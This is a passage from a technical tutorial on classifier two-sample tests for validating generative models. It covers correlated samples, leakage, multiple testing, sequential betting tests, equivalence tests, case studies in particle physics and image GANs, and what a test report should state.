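| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,172 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3,394 | 24% |
| 1 | 10 | 6,170 | 30% |

Dependence also reduces power. At a correlation of 0.1, a test with 617 examples and the binomial threshold has 73% power instead of 80%, as well as more false alarms. Correcting the threshold brings the false-alarm rate back to 5% but lowers power to 56%.

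Drawing more outputs from the same prompts soon stops helping. At $\rho=0.1$, ten outputs from one prompt are equivalent to about five independent examples, and even unlimited outputs from that prompt are equivalent to only $1/\rho=10$. New prompts are a better use of computing time.

These figures assume that the real examples come in similar groups. If the real examples are independent and make up half the test set, only the generated examples' share of the variance grows, and the factor is 1.45 rather than 1.9. Dependence can reduce the variance if every prompt has equal numbers of human and generated answers. A classifier that reacts only to the topic then gets half of each prompt's answers right and half wrong, so the errors cancel within the prompt.

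In a simulation chain, the correlation between calls usually falls as the number of steps between them grows. If calls $k$ steps apart have correlation $\phi^k$, the variance of the accuracy in a long chain is about $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$ times what it would be with independent calls. At $\phi=0.9$ this factor is 19, so 19,000 successive states give about the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. The tester can keep only widely spaced states, or run many separate chains and treat each chain as a group.

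The correlation can also be estimated from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which concerns tests of language models where several questions share one passage, recommends the *clustered standard error*. Let $s_i$ be 1 if call $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The squared standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{i\ne j}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s),$$

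where the inner sum covers pairs within a group. Dividing this by the ordinary $\mathrm{SE}^2$ gives an estimate of the design effect. With fixed class counts, $\bar s$ should be the accuracy on the example's own class. Otherwise a classifier that calls most examples real will appear to have correlated errors even when the examples are independent. The method needs many groups, because it estimates the variance from the differences between them. *Position* (2025), which advises against normal approximations in language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred examples, finds that confidence intervals based on them also fail for grouped questions.

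### Splitting and shuffling whole groups

Each group should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Suppose a perfect image generator produces ten pictures for each of 100 prompts, and the tester puts five pictures from each prompt in the training set and five in the test set. The real photographs all show different scenes. A classifier can memorize the 100 prompted scenes and label any similar picture as generated, which would give it nearly 100% accuracy even though the generator is perfect. The design effect can't correct this because it adjusts only the variance, and the dependence has also raised the expected accuracy.

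Permutation tests also have to account for the groups. If every group is either all real or all generated, the tester shuffles the labels of whole groups. If each prompt has both human and generated answers, the tester shuffles labels within each prompt.

Shuffling whole groups limits how small the p-value can be when there are few groups. Five real and five generated groups allow 252 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.004, however many examples each group holds. With three groups of each kind, it is 0.05. The method also requires real and generated groups to have the same structure when the generator is perfect. If real photographs come singly and generated ones in tens, whole-group shuffling isn't valid. Testing one output per prompt avoids this problem.

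### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test examples reaches the classifier before the test. Suppose 2% of test examples also appear in the training set with the same label, and the classifier has memorized them. Its expected accuracy against a perfect generator is then $0.98\times0.5+0.02=51\%$. With 10,000 test examples, the test wrongly rejects that generator 64% of the time, and with 100,000 it almost always does.

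Choosing a classifier by its test accuracy is a milder form of leakage. If a tester tries ten classifiers whose predictions are independent, each at the 5% significance level, and reports the best, a perfect generator fails with probability $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$. The same problem arises when test accuracy is used to choose when to stop training or which features to use. These choices need a separate validation set.

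Leakage from the generator's own training data has the opposite effect: it hides a flaw, because a generator that merely copies those data can pass. Using new real images allows the test to detect the copying. Suppose the generator outputs random copies of its 50,000 training images, and the classifier is trained on 10,000 new real images and 10,000 generated ones. About 18% of later outputs will repeat an image from the generated training examples. A classifier that labels these repeats as generated and everything else as real is right 59% of the time, so about 190 test examples are enough to detect the copying.

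Testers should therefore be careful about removing duplicates. Copies that come from a data-collection error, or from drawing repeatedly on one prompt, should all go in the training set or all go in the test set. But if independent runs of the generator produce the same image, the repetition is a property of the generator, and deleting the copies would remove the evidence of it.

### Testing many generators

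In 20 independent tests of perfect generators at $\alpha=0.05$, the probability of at least one rejection is $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$. A developer who tests every saved version of a model during training can easily run 20 tests.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here $0.05/20=0.0025$. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests are dependent. The tests usually are dependent if all 20 reuse the same real examples, because an unusual real sample can make several perfect generators fail together.

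The stricter level raises $z_{1-\alpha}$ from 1.645 to 2.807. For 80% power in each test, the test-set size grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2.807+0.842}{1.645+0.842}\right)^2\approx2.15,$$

from 617 examples to about 1,330. The cost rises slowly after that, and even 1,000 tests need only 3.6 times the original size. A permutation test at the level 0.0025 needs at least 399 shuffles instead of 19.

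### Stopping early or adding data after a near miss

Suppose a tester doubles the test set and tests again whenever the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, say 0.07. The overall false-alarm rate is then about 7% instead of 5%. Doubling after every failure to reject raises it to 8%. Checking ten times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, raises it to about 17%. A tester who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually reject even a perfect generator.

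Two planned tests at 2.5% each would keep the total false-positive rate within 5%. But a tester who ran the first test at 5% can't restore that guarantee afterwards. Ordinary two-sample tests don't allow a tester to keep collecting data and testing as it arrives, as *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) notes, but sequential tests do.

### Betting on each new label

A sequential classifier test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before seeing whether each example is real or generated, stakes a share $\lambda$ of the current money on the classifier's prediction. A correct prediction multiplies the money by $1+\lambda$ and a wrong one by $1-\lambda$. If the generator is perfect and fair coin flips decide the labels, no strategy makes money on average. An increase in the money is therefore evidence of a difference, and the test rejects the null hypothesis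 when the money reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 units at $\alpha=0.05$.

The wealth is an *e-value*, which is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A short argument shows why the tester can stop at any time:

1. Let the tester stop betting when wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $N$ examples if it never does. Call the final wealth $K$.
2. Under the null hypothesis, no bet changes the expected wealth, and neither does declining to bet. So $\mathbb E[K]=1$.
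3. $K$ is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ whenever the test rejects. So $1=\mathbb E[K]\ge\frac1\alpha\Pr(\text{reject within }N\text{ examples})$.

The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most $\alpha$ for every $N$, and also with no limit on $N$. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*. A tester who stops for another reason, such as an exhausted budget, may miss a later rejection but does not raise the probability of a false alarm above $\alpha$.

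The argument still holds if the stake and the classifier change between bets, provided that both depend only on earlier examples. The tester can therefore bet on each example and then train on it, which uses every example for both testing and training without leakage or a fixed split.

Betting tests can still give false detections when observations are dependent. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which each pair of observations is $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ with equal probability. The two positions have the same distribution, but one kind of bet on both members of the pair multiplies wealth by 4 half the time and by 0 otherwise, so average wealth doubles each round although there is nothing to detect. With several outputs per prompt, the tester can make one bet per prompt, using the average payoff over that prompt's outputs. Another option is to run ten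 tests, each with one output per prompt, and average their final e-values. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an average is still an e-value, even if the tests are dependent.

### How fast the wealth grows

If the true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, the logarithm of wealth grows fastest when the stake is $\lambda=2\varepsilon$, and it then grows by about $2\varepsilon^2$ per example. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the best stake is 10% each time, and wealth takes about 600 examples on average to reach 20 units.

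The tester doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so has to adjust the stake during the test. In *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023) adjust it after every bet and never stake more than half of the current wealth. They prove that, for a fixed classifier, the logarithm of wealth eventually grows by at least $\varepsilon^2$ per example. If the classifier is continually retrained, their test is certain to reject eventually, provided the classifier is better than chance on average.

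Podkopaev and Ramdas also let the payoff depend on the classifier's score, so that a confident call wins or loses more. For a small shift in a normal mean, betting with the ideal scores makes the logarithm of wealth grow $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times as fast as betting on the calls. The same factor separates accuracy from the difference in means when $n$ is fixed. Staking everything on the scores is best if they are exactly right, but at full stakes a single confident mistake can wipe out nearly all the wealth. In simulations with normal distributions up to 0.5 standard deviations apart, full stakes did better than adaptive stakes with the ideal classifier but worse with a learned one.

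Podkopaev and Ramdas used 802 photographs of faces to test whether happy, neutral and surprised expressions differ from afraid, angry and disgusted ones. A small neural network and a sequential kernel test both reached 100% power over 200 random orderings, but the network needed fewer photographs. They also prove that their test stays valid if the real and generated distributions drift together over time, as long as the examples remain independent. A permutation test can fail in that situation.

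### Betting in batches

Pandeva and colleagues bet on one batch at a time. The classifier trains on all earlier batches, then assigns a probability to each label in the new batch. The batch's e-value is the probability the classifier gave to the true labels, divided by their probability under the best constant guess, which is the batch's own share of each class. The running product of these e-values is the wealth. The tester doesn't need to know the class proportions in advance, because the constant guess takes them from the batch.

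They compared this test with three classifier tests that split the data once, using 100 repetitions at $\alpha=0.05$:

| Data | Batch size | Result for the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Two mixtures of nine bell-shaped clusters with different spreads | 90 | First to reach full power |
| Positive and negative facial expressions | 64 | Less power in small samples, but first to reach 100% |
| Handwritten digits, with 50%, 70% or 100% of one sample from a GAN | 64 | Highest power at all three shares |

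Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout, but the comparison probably favours the betting test. The other tests split their data 5:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so only a seventh of the examples counted towards the result. An equal split between training and testing would have given them 3.5 times as many test examples, though less training data.

Batches of 16 or 32 generally led to rejection after fewer examples than batches of 128 did, but they required more rounds of training. Batches of eight sometimes reduced power, which Pandeva and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

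### Newer sequential tests

Ramdas shows that when a test bets on independent pairs of one real and one generated example, the logarithm of its wealth can't grow faster in the long run than twice the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* per pair. This divergence measures how far two distributions are from their average and is zero only if they are identical. He also constructs a test that reaches this limit for any two distributions, without knowing them in advance.

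Practical versions need time to learn. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, a version that learns class probabilities rejected after 37.7 pairs on average, compared with 52.8 for an earlier kernel betting test. For a shift of half a standard deviation in one of ten dimensions, the averages were 214 and 325. The kernel test needed fewer pairs for coins with a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, taking 150 compared with 159.

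Updating a whole neural network during the test also has mixed effects. Ramdas started with a network trained on upright digits and used it to distinguish rotated 3s from rotated 8s. Updating the whole network made the logarithm of wealth grow 30% faster than updating only its final layer. When the two samples were different mixtures of the same rotated digits, updating the whole network delayed rejection slightly, from 97 pairs to 101.

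*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) considers a related problem in which a classifier, trained once on historical data, labels a stream of unknown origin, such as text that may be human- or machine-written. The test bets on those labels. More historical data can shorten the test, but some delay remains even with an unlimited amount. The false-alarm guarantee requires the classifier to assign examples from the null source to that source more often than to any one alternative. A two-sample test with known labels does not require this.

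### What flexibility costs

At $\varepsilon=0.05$, a fixed test needs 617 examples for 80% power. A bettor who knows the ideal stake but must stop by 617 examples rejects only about 65% of the time, and needs a limit of about 870 to reach 80%. With that limit, the bettor often stops early if the generator has this flaw, using about 510 examples on average. If the generator is perfect, the test almost always runs to the limit.

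A sequential test loses much more power when the size of the difference is unknown. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, consider 100 normal observations with a mean 0.3 standard deviations above zero. The ordinary fixed-sample test has 91% power. A standard sequential test has 79% if it uses the true mean and 47% if it has to estimate the mean as the data arrive.

The loss is worst for differences close to the detection limit. Ramdas studies data with a fixed number of possible outcomes and shrinks the difference in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so that it stays equally hard to detect with an ordinary test as $n$ grows. The power of a test that rejects when the e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ then tends to zero, because the penalty for having to learn the distributions grows with $\log n$. A permutation test that uses the same statistic at a fixed $n$ keeps its power, which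 tends to 52% in one of his examples. A fixed-$n$ test is therefore usually the better choice when the generator is very good and the amount of data is known in advance.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes the loss of power as a consequence of stopping early. Koning and van Meer argue that this loss is avoidable. They start from any valid fixed-sample test and, after each observation, calculate the probability under the null hypothesis that the full test will reject. This probability can be validly reported at any time, and at the planned $n$ it becomes the fixed-sample test's decision, so no power is lost.

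The method suits accuracy tests because the null distribution of the number of correct calls is known exactly when labels come from coin flips. Suppose a tester plans to run a fixed classifier on 1,000 examples and reject the null hypothesis if at least 527 calls are correct. After 600 examples, 330 calls are correct, so rejection requires at least 197 correct calls in the remaining 400. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of this is 64%. The tester can therefore stop there and test new data at a significance level of 0.64, and the overall false-alarm rate remains below 5%.

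However, a test that keeps its full power can't reject much earlier than planned. Before the planned end, rejection is certain only once 527 predictions are correct. A classifier with a true accuracy of 54% needs about 976 examples to reach that count, only 24 fewer than the planned 1,000.

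## Judging a generative model from the result

Even a valid test gives only a pass or a fail, which doesn't measure how good the generator is. The result also depends on the size of the test set, so a poor generator often passes if the set is small, and a very good one fails if it is large enough.

### Passing with a serious flaw

Suppose a classifier labels 515 of 1,000 test examples correctly. Its accuracy of 51.5% is below the rejection threshold of 52.6%, so the generator passes, with a p-value of 0.18. But the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's true accuracy runs from 48.4% to 54.6%. The data are therefore still compatible with an accuracy excess of 0.04, even though the test had an 81% chance of detecting an excess that large.

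The generator would also have passed if the classifier had labelled only 490 examples correctly, but the interval would then run from 45.9% to 52.1%, which excludes an excess of 0.04. The two passes support different conclusions about the generator, and readers cannot see this difference if the tester reports only the verdict.

### Failing because of a trivial one

With a million test examples, the rejection threshold is 50.08%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 50.2% exceeds it 99% of the time. If that classifier is close to the best possible one, the total variation distance is about 0.004, so the generator's probability for any event is off by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Many users would accept such a generator.

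Limited training data is enough to guarantee some error in a generative model. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, fitted a normal distribution to 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 draws from a standard normal. The fitted model had exactly the right form, so its only errors were in the estimated mean and spread. Their goodness-of-fit test, which compares new draws with the fitted density, rejected the model once the new draws outnumbered the training draws.

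Classifier accuracy is less sensitive than their test, but with enough test examples it also detects a generator's estimation error. If the fitted mean is off by one standard error, even the best classifier needs about 39 times as many test examples as the generator had training examples for 80% power. The errors add up over dimensions, so with $d$ independent dimensions the factor is about $39/d$. If a generator has estimated 100 means from 10,000 examples, the best classifier's accuracy is about 0.02 above chance, and about 3,900 test examples are enough to detect the difference. A better-designed generator would fail too, because no method can estimate those means much more precisely from the same data.

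Badaracco and colleagues therefore change the null hypothesis. They test whether the data are compatible with the generator within the uncertainty of its fit, so a rejection points to a flaw in the model's form. In their example, the median p-value then stayed near 0.5 for test sets of up to a million draws. The method needs a reliable estimate of the uncertainty, which they can calculate for mixtures of normal distributions in a few dimensions. When they tried ensembles of neural networks, the estimated uncertainties were too small for large test sets. For most image generators, the tester still has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

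How to judge a generative model from the test result depends on how the model will be used. Badaracco and colleagues distinguish uses where a wrong model only wastes effort, for example because an exact check follows, from uses where the model is the standard of comparison. In the second case, a physicist who compares collision data with a generator's prediction of ordinary background events could mistake the generator's error for evidence of a new particle.

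### Comparing two generators

Generator A has an accuracy excess of 0.04, and its developer tests it on 500 examples. Generator B is better, with an excess of 0.012, but its developer tests it on 20,000. The power formula gives the chance that each generator fails the test at $\alpha=0.05$.

| | 500 test examples | 20,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A, $\varepsilon=0.04$ | 56% | over 99.9% |
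| Generator B, $\varepsilon=0.012$ | 13% | 96% |

So A passes its test 44% of the time and B fails its test 96% of the time. If the tests are independent, there is a 42% chance that A, the worse generator, passes while B, the better one, fails.

Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real generators in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*. They trained normalizing flows on 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 examples from the same four-dimensional distribution and reported each result as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the p-value. With 10,000 test examples each, the median Z-scores were 9.9, 4.8 and 1.9, so more training data gave a better generator. But when they tested the best generator on 40,000 examples, its score rose to 5.9, which is worse than the 4.8 that the second-best generator scored on 10,000. Diefenbacher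 and colleagues warn that the chi-squared statistic for binned data also depends on sample size, and they consider it most useful for ranking generators at fixed sample sizes.

Equal test-set sizes make p-values comparable but don't make the pass/fail verdicts informative. With 20,000 examples each, generators A and B both almost always fail. Their accuracies still differ clearly, at about 54.0% for A and 51.2% for B, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.7 percentage points. With 500 examples each, the worse generator gets the lower accuracy by chance 19% of the time.

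The sample size for a comparison follows from the variance of the difference. If the two test sets are independent, each accuracy contributes a variance of about $1/(4n)$, so for a two-sided test each generator needs

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{2(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B)^2}.$$

Detecting a gap of 0.028 between the classifier accuracies for two generators takes about 5,000 test examples per generator at $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power. Using the same real examples in both test sets usually reduces the noise in the measured gap, since an unusual real example tends to affect both accuracies in the same direction. The tester then has to calculate the variance from the paired results.

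The classifier procedure also has to be the same, including the training-set size, input features and tuning method. In the earlier pilot example, the excess followed the curve $0.04-0.8/\sqrt{n_{\rm tr}}$. On that curve, for the same generator, a classifier trained on 1,000 examples has a true accuracy of 51.5%, and one trained on 4,000 has 52.7%. A confidence interval from the test set doesn't include this effect. Repeating the training several times for each generator shows how much of the gap could come from chance in training.

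### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

The measured excess tends to be too high when a test with low power rejects. The next table shows the size of this overestimate for 1,000 test examples, using the normal approximation.

| True excess | Power | Average measured excess when the test rejects | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.034 | 3.4 times |
| 0.02 | 35% | 0.037 | 1.8 times |
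| 0.04 | 81% | 0.045 | 1.1 times |
| 0.05 | 94% | 0.052 | 1.04 times |

The first two rows have almost the same measured excess, although one generator's true excess is twice the other's. Comparing only significant results from small tests therefore makes it hard to tell good generators from mediocre ones.

The running example of 116 correct calls out of 200, or 58%, might be a case of this. If the classifier's true accuracy were 55%, a test with 200 examples would reject 41% of the time, and the measured accuracy in those cases would average 58.3%, close to the 58% observed.

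Card and colleagues call this a *type-M (magnitude) error*. In their example of two dialogue systems, where the true preference is 65%, surveys of 100 people with significant results overestimate it by about 1.5 percentage points on average, while surveys of 25 people with significant results give an estimate of about 76%. They add that if researchers publish only significant results, a whole literature can overstate effects in this way.

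An exaggerated excess can also lead to a follow-up test that is too small. A tester who measures 0.034 and wants 80% power for a follow-up would calculate that about 1,300 test examples are enough. If the true excess is 0.01, a follow-up of that size has a power of about 18%. Planning for the smallest excess that matters is safer. The simplest way to remove the exaggeration is to measure the same classifier's accuracy on new test examples and report the result whether or not it is significant.

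### Testing for similarity directly

A tester who wants evidence that the generator is good should make "the generator is not good enough" the null hypothesis. This is an *equivalence test*. The tester first chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$, the smallest accuracy excess that would be unacceptable, and then tests

$$H_0:\ \varepsilon\ge\varepsilon_0\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \varepsilon<\varepsilon_0.$$

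Rejecting this null hypothesis is good news for the generator. A false conclusion that the excess is below the tolerance is most likely when $\varepsilon$ is exactly $\varepsilon_0$. The held-out accuracy then has mean $\tfrac12+\varepsilon_0$ and variance $(\tfrac14-\varepsilon_0^2)/n$, with labels from coin flips. To keep the chance of that mistake at $\alpha$, the tester concludes that $\varepsilon<\varepsilon_0$ only if

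$$\hat t<\frac12+\varepsilon_0-z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14-\varepsilon_0^2}{n}}.$$

Next, suppose that the true excess is zero. The accuracy then has mean $\tfrac12$ and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The test reaches the right conclusion with probability $1-\beta$ if the limit lies $z_{1-\beta}$ of these standard deviations above $\tfrac12$:

$$\varepsilon_0-z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14-\varepsilon_0^2}{n}}=\frac{z_{1-\beta}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

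Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon_0^2}+z_{1-\beta}/2}{\varepsilon_0}\right)^2.$$

For $\varepsilon_0=0.02$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power,

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.4996+0.4208}{0.02}\right)^2=62.13^2\approx3{,}860.$$

This is almost the same as the 3,863 examples that the ordinary test needs to detect an excess of 0.02, because the two calculations are the same except that $0$ and $\varepsilon_0$ swap roles.

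The figure of 3,860 is for a true excess of zero, which is optimistic. If the true excess is 0.01, the accuracy is half as far from the tolerance, and the test needs about 15,400 examples. As the true excess approaches $\varepsilon_0$, the number of examples needed grows without limit.

With 3,860 examples, the tester can conclude that the excess is below 0.02 if the accuracy is below 50.7%, and that the distributions differ if it is above 51.3%. Accuracies between those values support neither conclusion. With more than about 6,760 examples, this gap closes and some accuracies support both conclusions. Often the most accurate description of a good generator is that its data differ from the real data but the classifier's excess is below the tolerance.

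Generator B meets a tolerance of 0.02 73% of the time on its 20,000 examples, although it nearly always fails the ordinary test. Generator A meets the tolerance only about 0.5% of the time on its 500 examples. A small test set no longer helps a bad generator, because 500 examples are usually too few to show that even a perfect generator's excess is below 0.02.

The tester can also put a tolerance into the ordinary test. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* tests the null hypothesis that two distributions differ by less than a chosen $\delta$, measured by the AUC of the best possible classifier. Rejection then means that the difference is larger than $\delta$, so a large test set no longer leads the tester to reject a generator for a negligible error. The earlier rule that a lower confidence bound on accuracy must reach 0.51 has the same purpose. But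 failing to reject this null hypothesis is not evidence that the generator is within the tolerance, and the tester needs the equivalence test to show that.

### An equivalence test covers only what the classifier can see

If a trained classifier's AUC exceeds $\tfrac12+\delta$, so does the best possible classifier's, and a rejection in the tolerance test therefore applies to the distributions themselves. A finding of equivalence applies only to the trained classifier because, for the reasons given earlier, a low excess for one classifier puts no upper limit on the TV. A larger test set makes the tester more certain only about that classifier.

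*ICare-DT* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting the condition of intensive-care patients, audits synthetic patient records with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of features. The paper contains a proof that for any such score and any AUC, including exactly 0.5, there are two distributions that produce this AUC but have no examples in common. Suppose that a real measurement is always $-1$ or $+1$ and a generated one is always $-2$ or $+2$, with equal probabilities. Both means are 0, and a score that rises with the measurement has an AUC of 0.5, yet the absolute value distinguishes every generated measurement from every real one.

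A developer who wants to pass an equivalence test therefore has a reason to choose a weak classifier. The tester can guard against this by planting a known error, as in the pilot study, and reporting how often the same training procedure detects it. If the procedure fails to detect the removal of a mode containing 10% of the data, accuracy only slightly above chance on the actual generator is weak evidence that it isn't missing such a mode.

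### What happened when accuracy was near perfect for every generator

The image experiments that Lopez-Paz and Oquab published in 2017 had the opposite problem, because the classifier was too good at finding an unimportant flaw. They trained GANs on photographs of bedrooms and faces for 1, 10, 50, 100 or 200 passes through the data, with four sizes of generator and four of discriminator. They tested each GAN on 10,000 held-out examples with a neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a kernel test.

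On raw pixels, the checkerboard patterns mentioned earlier let the classifier tell every GAN's samples from real images with near-perfect accuracy. The distributions did differ, so the result was correct, but it was useless for choosing among the generators, and a larger test set would not have helped.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab then switched to features from a pretrained network, ResNet-34, which respond mainly to edges, textures and shapes. With these features, the tests ranked the generators, and the published examples from the top of the ranking look good while those from the bottom look bad. Lopez-Paz and Oquab admit that the rankings are hard to check objectively, but suggest that the rankings could help a developer decide when to stop training or which model to keep.

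Switching from pixels to network features also changed the hypothesis being tested, from whether the images have the same distribution to whether their features do. If two sets of images had the same distribution, any features computed from them would too, so a rejection on features still shows that the image distributions differ. A pass on features doesn't rule out differences that the features fail to capture, possibly including checkerboards. Testing on features was acceptable for judging how natural the images look, but it would be a poor choice for a generator whose output goes to another program, which might react to the pixel patterns.

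They suggest using the area under the classifier's training curve to compare generators when its accuracy reaches 100% for all of them. The area shows how quickly the classifier learns to separate each generator's images from the real data. They also suggest comparing the generated images first with the generator's training images and then with new ones. A good generator should get similar accuracy in both comparisons, and a much lower accuracy against the training images suggests that it has copied them.

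### Current practice

Particle physicists use large samples and usually build the null distribution by simulation. Cappelli and colleagues tested FlowSim, a generator of particle jets, by comparing 5,000 to 200,000 of its jets with a million from a conventional simulator. They used the log-odds method of Grosso and colleagues, described earlier, and ran it on 200 datasets from the simulator alone to find the null distribution.

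The same generator had a median Z-score of 0.34 with 5,000 jets, which is unremarkable, and 11.8 with 200,000, which is overwhelming evidence of a flaw. With 200 simulated datasets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/201$, a Z-score of about 2.6, so Cappelli and colleagues extrapolate larger Z-scores from a fitted chi-squared curve. They checked that the curve fits the simulated values, but they don't know why it does. There is little doubt about the rejection at 200,000 jets, but the Z-score of 11.8 shouldn't be treated as exact.

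They also report how the discrepancy depends on sample size. FlowSim's discrepancy stays below one standard deviation for up to about 10,000 jets and below three for up to about 40,000. A physicist who needs only a few thousand jets can expect this test to find no clear discrepancy in them.

In *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) deform a known distribution in seven ways, such as shifting its mean or weakening its correlations, and report the smallest deformation each test detects instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. Their samples hold 10,000 to 100,000 examples each, and they set the thresholds using 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons of the reference with itself. With 20,000 examples of 20 correlated quantities, the smallest shift in the mean that the classifier-based test detected was 0.054, compared with 0.070 to 0.084 for the other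 sample-based tests. An ideal test that knew both densities could detect a shift of 0.011.

Those limits make all the tests look slightly more sensitive than they are. Grossi and colleagues define the smallest detectable deformation as the one at which the average test statistic equals the threshold. A test detects a deformation of that size only about half the time, so a limit based on 80% power would be higher.

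**Gravitational-wave astronomy.** *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* has the most careful power calculation of these examples. Before judging the generator, it added errors to real data: a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one of 13 quantities, and similar changes in spread and correlation. It then calculated how many examples each of four tests needs for 95% power at $\alpha=0.05$. The most demanding test, which counts examples in small regions of the data space, needed at least 30,000 examples per sample, and about 47,000 were available. The classifier test calculates its p-value from the AUC, not the accuracy, and the power calculation treats the AUC as approximately normal.

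The generator passed. Because the power was 95%, each test would miss an error as large as the planted ones at most 5% of the time, so a pass works like an equivalence test at the 5% level for those particular errors. At the more usual 80% power, the level would be 20%, and a pass would be weaker evidence.

The paper also calls a generator "correct" if its discrepancy is below the planted size, and gives 5% as the rate at which the test rejects a correct generator. That rate holds only when the discrepancy is zero. If a one-sided accuracy test has 95% power to detect a given excess over chance accuracy, it rejects a generator with half that excess about 50% of the time.

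In simulation-based inference, researchers train a network on simulated data to generate plausible values of a model's parameters for a given observation. A classifier can compare these values with ones from a trusted but slower method. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) also describes a local version that doesn't need the slower method. The tester draws sets of parameters, simulates an observation from each set, and trains a classifier to tell the true parameters from the network's, given the observation.

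They recommend judging the classifier by its accuracy, its AUC or the density ratios it learned. They illustrate the effects of several known errors with 1,000 samples and ten repetitions. The classifier's performance curve departed clearly from chance in every case but didn't show which error was present. The distribution of the density ratios was more informative. Dax and colleagues describe nearly all such checks as necessary but not sufficient, so passing them doesn't prove that the inference is accurate.

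They use "accuracy" to mean the fraction of correct calls among examples that the classifier labels as real, which is normally called precision. The known power formula applies to accuracy over all test examples, so using it for precision would give the wrong answer.

**Tabular data and text.** For synthetic tables and logs, some researchers use the classifier's performance as a score. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a simple classifier to separate real from synthetic sequences of log events and reports the cross-validated AUC. In its definition of this measure, values closer to 0.50 are better, and there is no rejection threshold. Without a sample size and an interval, a reader can't tell whether an AUC of 0.53 reflects a real difference. A binomial or standard AUC formula wouldn't settle the question either, because cross-validated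 predictions are not independent. For text, the earlier method that repeats the random split and combines the p-values gives a formal test.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a generator from a classifier two-sample test only if they know the following.

- **The data.** The source of the real examples, whether the generator trained on any of them, and whether the classifier received raw data or computed features.
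- **The classifier.** Its type, the number of training examples from each class, how the tester chose it, and how much its accuracy varied between trainings.
- **The test set.** The number of real and generated examples, whether the class counts were fixed, and the number of independent groups if several examples share a prompt or a source.
- **The statistic.** Whether it is overall accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUC, and the classification cut-off if there is one.
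- **The null distribution.** The significance level and the source of the threshold, such as a binomial formula, label shuffles or simulated datasets, with the number of shuffles or simulations.
- **The planned sensitivity.** The smallest excess or planted error that the tester wanted to detect, and the power against it, both fixed before the test.
- **The result.** The measured value with its confidence interval and p-value, whether or not the test rejected.
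- **The tolerance.** If the report says that the generator is good enough, the value of $\varepsilon_0$ and the reason for choosing it.
- **The other tests.** How many generators, classifiers and interim looks at the data there were, including the ones that gave no significant result.

For example, suppose that a classifier labels 10,240 of 20,000 independent test examples correctly. The true labels were set by coin flips, and a tolerance of 0.02 for accuracy above 50% was chosen in advance. The report could give an accuracy of 51.2%, with a 95% interval from 50.5% to 51.9% and a p-value of 0.0003. The generated data therefore differ from the real data, with a TV of at least 0.012 at 95% confidence. The one-sided upper bound on this classifier's true accuracy is 51.8%, so its excess over 50% is within the tolerance. The report would then list the planted errors that classifiers trained by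 the same procedure detected and those they missed.
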